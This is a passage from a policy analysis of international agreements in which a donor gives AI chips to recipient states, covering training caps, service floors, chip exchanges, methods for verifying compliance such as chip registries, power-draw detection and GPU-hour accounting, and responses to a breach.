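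For a smaller gift, inference-only chips may have no advantage over GPUs. Suppose A leaves the agreement but wants to keep serving as many users as it did originally. If it had received 5,000 GPUs, it would use 6,000 of its 15,000 for serving and have 9,000 for training. If it had received inference-only chips worth 5,000 GPUs, it would add 1,000 of its own GPUs to them for serving and again have 9,000 for training. The type of chip matters only if A is willing to let its service fall below the old level, or if the gift is larger than the service it wants to keep. A government that abandons a treaty to race for a more powerful model might well cut its chatbot service, but a donor shouldn't count the full difference between the two gifts as a gain in safety.

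The saving in monitoring also depends on how the agreement defines an AI chip. Scher and colleagues define AI chips to include those designed for inference, so large clusters of donated chips would have to go into declared, inspected buildings like other AI chips. Their draft would also restrict research into more powerful or efficient AI chips, which could prevent anyone from designing the inference-only chip. An agreement that relies on such chips needs to allow their design and to inspect them less strictly once experts have confirmed that they can't be used for training.

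So the objection is right that the cap offsets most of the gain. Inference-only chips are a safeguard in case the cap fails, and they are worth the extra cost and delay mainly when the gift is large or the recipient is likely to leave the agreement.

### Matching the options to the recipients

The exchange is impractical for recipient C, which serves its users on 300,000 GPUs. Its gift of 400,000 chips does the work of only 100,000 GPUs, so the donor would have to send more than three times as many chips before C could give up all its serving GPUs and still benefit. B's gift does the work of more than 12 times its serving stock, so B could hand over all 400 of its serving GPUs with little effect on its service. But since B would gain only 240 usable GPUs for training, a donor might reasonably let it keep its serving GPUs and concentrate on its later purchases. Whether the exchange would work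 for A depends on how much the donor is prepared to give.

| Recipient | Gift against serving stock, in GPUs | Main commitment | What to add | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, smaller gift | 5,000 against 6,000 | Cap on total training at the level of 4,000 GPUs | A fixed 60% of its own GPUs on serving | A can move 2,000 GPUs at once if it leaves the agreement |
| A, larger gift | 10,000 against 6,000 | Exchange of all 6,000 serving GPUs | Cap on new and rented GPUs | A depends on donated chips for all its serving |
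| B | 5,000 against 400 | Limit of 100 new GPUs a year | Exchange of the 400 serving GPUs, if even a small gain matters | One undeclared lease abroad could outweigh the limit |
| C | 100,000 against 300,000 | Cap on total training, including on chips C makes itself | Delivery in stages, starting after C declares its chips | Hiding 1% of its GPUs would give C 5,000 for secret training |

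## Checking compliance and responding to a breach

Inspecting recipient A's 20,000 donated chips can't show whether the gift has increased training, because any increase happens on A's own 10,000 GPUs. The donor therefore needs access to those GPUs, which A may consider secret.

How much access inspectors need depends on the commitment. For a chip exchange, they count the GPUs A hands over and check their serial numbers. A cap on general-purpose chips requires a complete register, because counting the GPUs A declares doesn't rule out others. For a service floor or a training cap, inspectors also have to know what the GPUs are doing.

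A floor is easier to check than a training cap. Under a floor, A only has to show that 6,000 GPUs' worth of time went to its users, and inspectors can ignore the rest. Under a training cap, A has to show that none of its other GPUs, in any building, trained more than the agreement allows. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), splits that task into finding undeclared uses of known chips and finding undeclared chips. Failing at either is enough to miss a violation.

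Scher and Thiergart gave rough estimates in November 2024 of how feasible the main methods are and how long they would take to develop:

| Method | What happens | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Owners report every chip and its location | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspection | Inspectors compare serial numbers with the registry | High | Under 1 year |
| Outside measurements | Inspectors compare a chip's power use or data traffic with a recording of approved work | High | Under 2 years |
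| Partial re-running | Inspectors repeat samples of the declared work on trusted computers | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Chip-hour accounting | Inspectors subtract verified work from the hours available | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Connection limits | Slow links between groups of chips make large training runs impractical | High | Under 1 year |
| Reporting or restricting hardware | A secure processor beside the chip monitors or limits its work | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

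### Counting the chips

A registry lists who owns each chip and where it is, and the owner updates it after a sale or a move. Inspectors visit to check a random sample of serial numbers, while cameras and guarded exits show whether chips leave between visits. Scher and Thiergart think states could begin this immediately, and see access as the main obstacle. Fewer than 20 factories make the leading AI chips, so a registry could track new chips from production, but millions of older chips are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally.

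A donor can look for undeclared sites using methods that don't need the recipient's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite and thermal images, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. But Scher and Thiergart expect a search for secret data centres to be less reliable than tracking chips, and suggest it might work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. Such a search could help with recipient C, which has 500,000 GPUs, but would not help much with A, which has only 10,000. It would probably also miss a lease that doubled B's holdings.

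Whistleblowers may be more useful for smaller recipients. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are simple enough to start now, but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Measuring what the chips are doing

Training draws power in a regular cycle. The GPUs draw a lot while they calculate together and less while they exchange results, and in a large run they repeat this about once a second. Serving draws power less regularly because users' requests arrive at different times. A sensor on the power supply can detect the difference without access to the recipient's code or data.

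Three tests from 2026 suggest this could work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on AI models it had not seen before.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach on the same kind of chip. He recorded only the operator's declared work, which was inference and idling, and had the software flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The method depends on a complete and clean recording. When he left out idling, the software raised alarms almost continuously while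 the chip idled. Inspectors therefore need to be present for the recording and to repeat it when the permitted work changes.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one GPU. At that rate, 1,000 GPUs with a sensor each would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. The test also used a tiny model, with 168 million weights.

One meter for a whole building would be cheaper. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter that takes at least two readings a second could detect 96% or more of training runs that the operator did not try to conceal, with a 1% false-alarm rate. They tested this on simulated data. Each observation lasted five minutes, so a 1% rate would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. Inspectors could use such a meter to decide where to look,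 but not to prove a breach.

None of these methods shows whether inference serves users or training. If A's GPUs are generating attempts for reinforcement learning, a sensor may correctly report inference, even though the work should count toward the training cap. Inspectors need the operator's records to determine what the inference is for.

### Checking the operator's records

In partial re-running, the operator keeps the code, data, random settings and saved versions of the model from each job. Inspectors choose a few short segments at random and repeat them in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the GPUs probably did the declared work. The method also works for inference if the same input always produces the same output. Baker and colleagues think operators can arrange this in fairly straightforward ways. The trusted data centre is harder to arrange, because the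 work includes the recipient's most valuable secrets and both sides have to be sure that nothing leaks.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make the records hard to change later. A device on every data link between a data centre and the outside world would compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of everything that passes, and give inspectors only the hashes. Inspectors could later ask about a particular hash, and the operator would have to produce the matching data. Nobody has built the device, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It would suit a service floor well, because requests from outside users have to cross those links.

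Inspectors wouldn't have to check every record. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in k random checks is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would detect misreporting of 0.1% with 96% confidence, however many records there are. By the same formula, about 300 checks would detect misreporting of 1% with 95% confidence. The formula also applies to serial numbers in a chip registry. But sampling only tests the records that the operator supplies. Inspectors have to add up the hours in those records to find out whether they cover all the GPUs' time.

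### The hours of a thousand GPUs

Meters on the power supply to each server show how long its GPUs were running. Baker and colleagues then convert the work that inspectors have verified into time:

GPU-hours accounted for = verified operations ÷ (operations per hour at full speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of its full speed that a GPU reaches on a given kind of work. Suppose a site has 1,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour, and inspectors verify that the site did 4.68 × 10²³ operations of serving over 90 days. If serving runs at 10% of full speed, as Somala estimated for producing text, that work took 1.3 million GPU-hours.

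| Over 90 days | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (1,000 GPUs for 2,160 hours) | 2,160,000 |
| Switched off, according to the meters | 160,000 |
| Shown to be serving | 1,300,000 |
| Remainder | 700,000 |

Training commonly reaches about 50% of full speed, according to Baker and colleagues. The largest run the remainder could support is therefore:

700,000 × 3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations

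This ceiling is above the limit of 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft treaty, but it isn't evidence that anyone trained a model, because the GPUs may have been on and waiting for users. To bring the ceiling below the limit, the operator would have to account for about 145,000 more hours. If the operator declares some of those hours as permitted training, inspectors can verify that work by re-running samples of it.

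The result depends heavily on the utilisation assumed for the serving GPUs. If inspectors assume 20% instead of 10%, the same verified work accounts for only 650,000 hours and the ceiling rises to 2.4 × 10²⁴. A service floor of 600 GPUs at this site would be 1,296,000 hours, so the operator meets this floor at 10% but reaches only about half of it at 20%. Baker and colleagues prefer to overestimate utilisation, but acknowledge that an honest operator with inefficient software might then be unable to account for its own hours. They suggest using the best achievable utilisation and helping the operator to reach it. A donor and recipient could measure this together before they sign.

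They could also avoid some disputes by stating the training cap in GPU-hours for each chip model. For A, 4,000 GPUs over 90 days is 8.64 million GPU-hours. Inspectors would then not need to estimate how efficiently A trains, but they would still need to know how efficiently it serves.

Errors matter more for larger recipients. If inspectors misjudge 3% of the hours at the 1,000-GPU site, the error amounts to about 1.2 × 10²³ operations of training, well below the treaty limit. For C, the same 3% amounts to 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 58 times the limit. A method accurate enough for a small recipient could therefore miss a very large training run in C.

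### Restricting what the chips can do

Restrictions can reduce how much monitoring inspectors need to do. One example is the use of slow network cables, mentioned earlier, to limit GPUs to serving users. Scher and Thiergart favour slow connections only between groups of, say, 128 GPUs, with fast ones inside each group so that it can still serve users efficiently. Inspectors can check the cables and switches without seeing any code. However, the limits may also prevent permitted work with images or video, and better methods of training across distant sites could make them ineffective.

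Connection limits are better suited to enforcing a cap on the size of each training run than a cap on total training. At 50% of full speed, one group of 128 GPUs would need about six months to perform 10²⁴ operations. But A's 6,000 serving GPUs would make about 47 such groups, each of which could train a smaller model, so enforcing a cap on total training would still require an account of chip-hours.

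*Article VII*, a draft treaty article on verifying how chips are used, would also let inspectors limit a chip's calculation speed, memory speed or numerical precision. Limiting calculation speed could help here by making A's serving GPUs more like the H20. If the checks couldn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

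Hardware could eventually do some of this automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that sees the data and instructions going in and out. This processor could certify that a model was trained with less than a given amount of computing, without revealing the details. It could also block work above a threshold unless the owner had a licence. To enforce a commitment on training, the donor would have to fit these cases to A's own GPUs as well as to the donated chips.

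Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain, and early versions may be less secure. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version that sits beside existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Baker and colleagues don't expect that states could rely on either built-in features or outside devices without substantial further research. A donor making an offer soon would therefore have to depend mainly on registries, inspectors, interviews and connection limits.

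### Setting the baseline before the offer

A training cap or service floor needs a starting figure. If the donor announces an offer before inspectors have counted that figure, the recipient has a reason to change what the inspectors will find.

Suppose A learns that the donor will cap A's training at whatever level the first inspection finds. Before the inspectors arrive, A moves 1,000 GPUs from serving to training. The cap is then 5,000 GPUs instead of 4,000, and a floor on serving set at the same inspection is 5,000 instead of 6,000. Once the donated chips arrive, A can leave the 1,000 GPUs in training permanently, which gives it half the gain it would have made with no commitment. The only drawback for A is slower service for a few months. If A had to exchange all its serving GPUs for the donated chips, the same move would reduce the number it gave up. A recipient expecting a cap on its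 total stock could buy more chips early.

The donor should therefore use a period that ended before A had any reason to expect an offer. It can collect the data after announcing the offer, by asking for records that A or others made during that period for other reasons, such as job logs, electricity bills, cloud invoices and counts of tokens served. The donor can check A's electricity figures against the supplier's, if the supplier is independent of A.

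An average over a long period is harder to distort. If A anticipated the offer and moved 1,000 GPUs for one month, a 12-month average would change by only 83 GPUs, and a three-month average by 333. But a long average is unfair to a recipient that is growing. If A's training stock rose steadily from 3,000 to 4,000 GPUs over the year, its average would be 3,500, and a cap at that level would force A to cut back by 500. The donor could correct for this by estimating a trend from the whole year and setting the cap at the trend's final value.

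News of an offer may also leak while officials are still discussing it. A donor that expects to make several offers could publish a rule that all of them will use records from before a fixed date in the past. That date should not move even if negotiations take longer than planned, because moving it would give A another chance to shift its GPUs.

### Responding to a breach

The first sign of a breach will probably be ambiguous, such as a run of alarms or too many unexplained hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the particular site, then apply more intrusive checks there. If doubts remain, the inspectors can demand a temporary pause of the cluster or impose a partial penalty. At the 1,000-GPU site, they might start by asking for logs covering the 700,000 hours.

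The donor also has to find out who is responsible, since a company may have broken the rules without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose a duty to report violations. A government that should have noticed a violation and didn't report it would then share the blame.

For a clear breach, the donor has several possible responses, but some lose their force once the recipient has all its chips:

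| Response | Does it still work after the last delivery? |
|---|---|
| Stop further deliveries | No, unless the recipient needs replacements |
| Withhold spare parts and repairs | Yes, but slowly |
| Withhold new models | Only if the recipient depends on the donor for them |
| Suspend the donated chips | Yes, if the donor built in the means before delivery |
| Impose sanctions or export controls | Yes, at some cost to both sides |

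Withholding spare parts is a weak threat. If 5% of A's donated chips failed each year and A could not repair them, it would lose serving capacity equal to only 250 GPUs in the first year. Withholding new models is a stronger threat to a recipient with hardwired chips, but it has little effect on a recipient whose programmable chips run open models.

Suspension would be much quicker. Petrie and colleagues describe a chip that stops working unless its owner regularly installs a firmware update, such as every three months. The donor could withhold the update after a breach. In the worst case, A would have just installed one and could keep training on its 2,000 extra GPUs for another three months. That is long enough for about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice what DeepSeek-V3 took. A shorter interval would reduce this amount but would also give A less time to resolve a dispute or a technical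 fault before its service failed.

A recipient may refuse chips that a foreign government can switch off. China's concern about remote control of Nvidia's chips suggests this is a serious obstacle. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would make it harder for the donor to use suspension as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

Suspending the donated chips would hurt A's service as much as cutting off remote access, but it wouldn't stop A from training on its own GPUs. If A cared more about training than about its users, it could keep the extra 2,000 GPUs in training. The threat of suspension is stronger after a chip exchange. If A has given up all 6,000 of its serving GPUs, suspension would leave it with no service, and it could restore service only by moving GPUs from the 4,000 it has in training.
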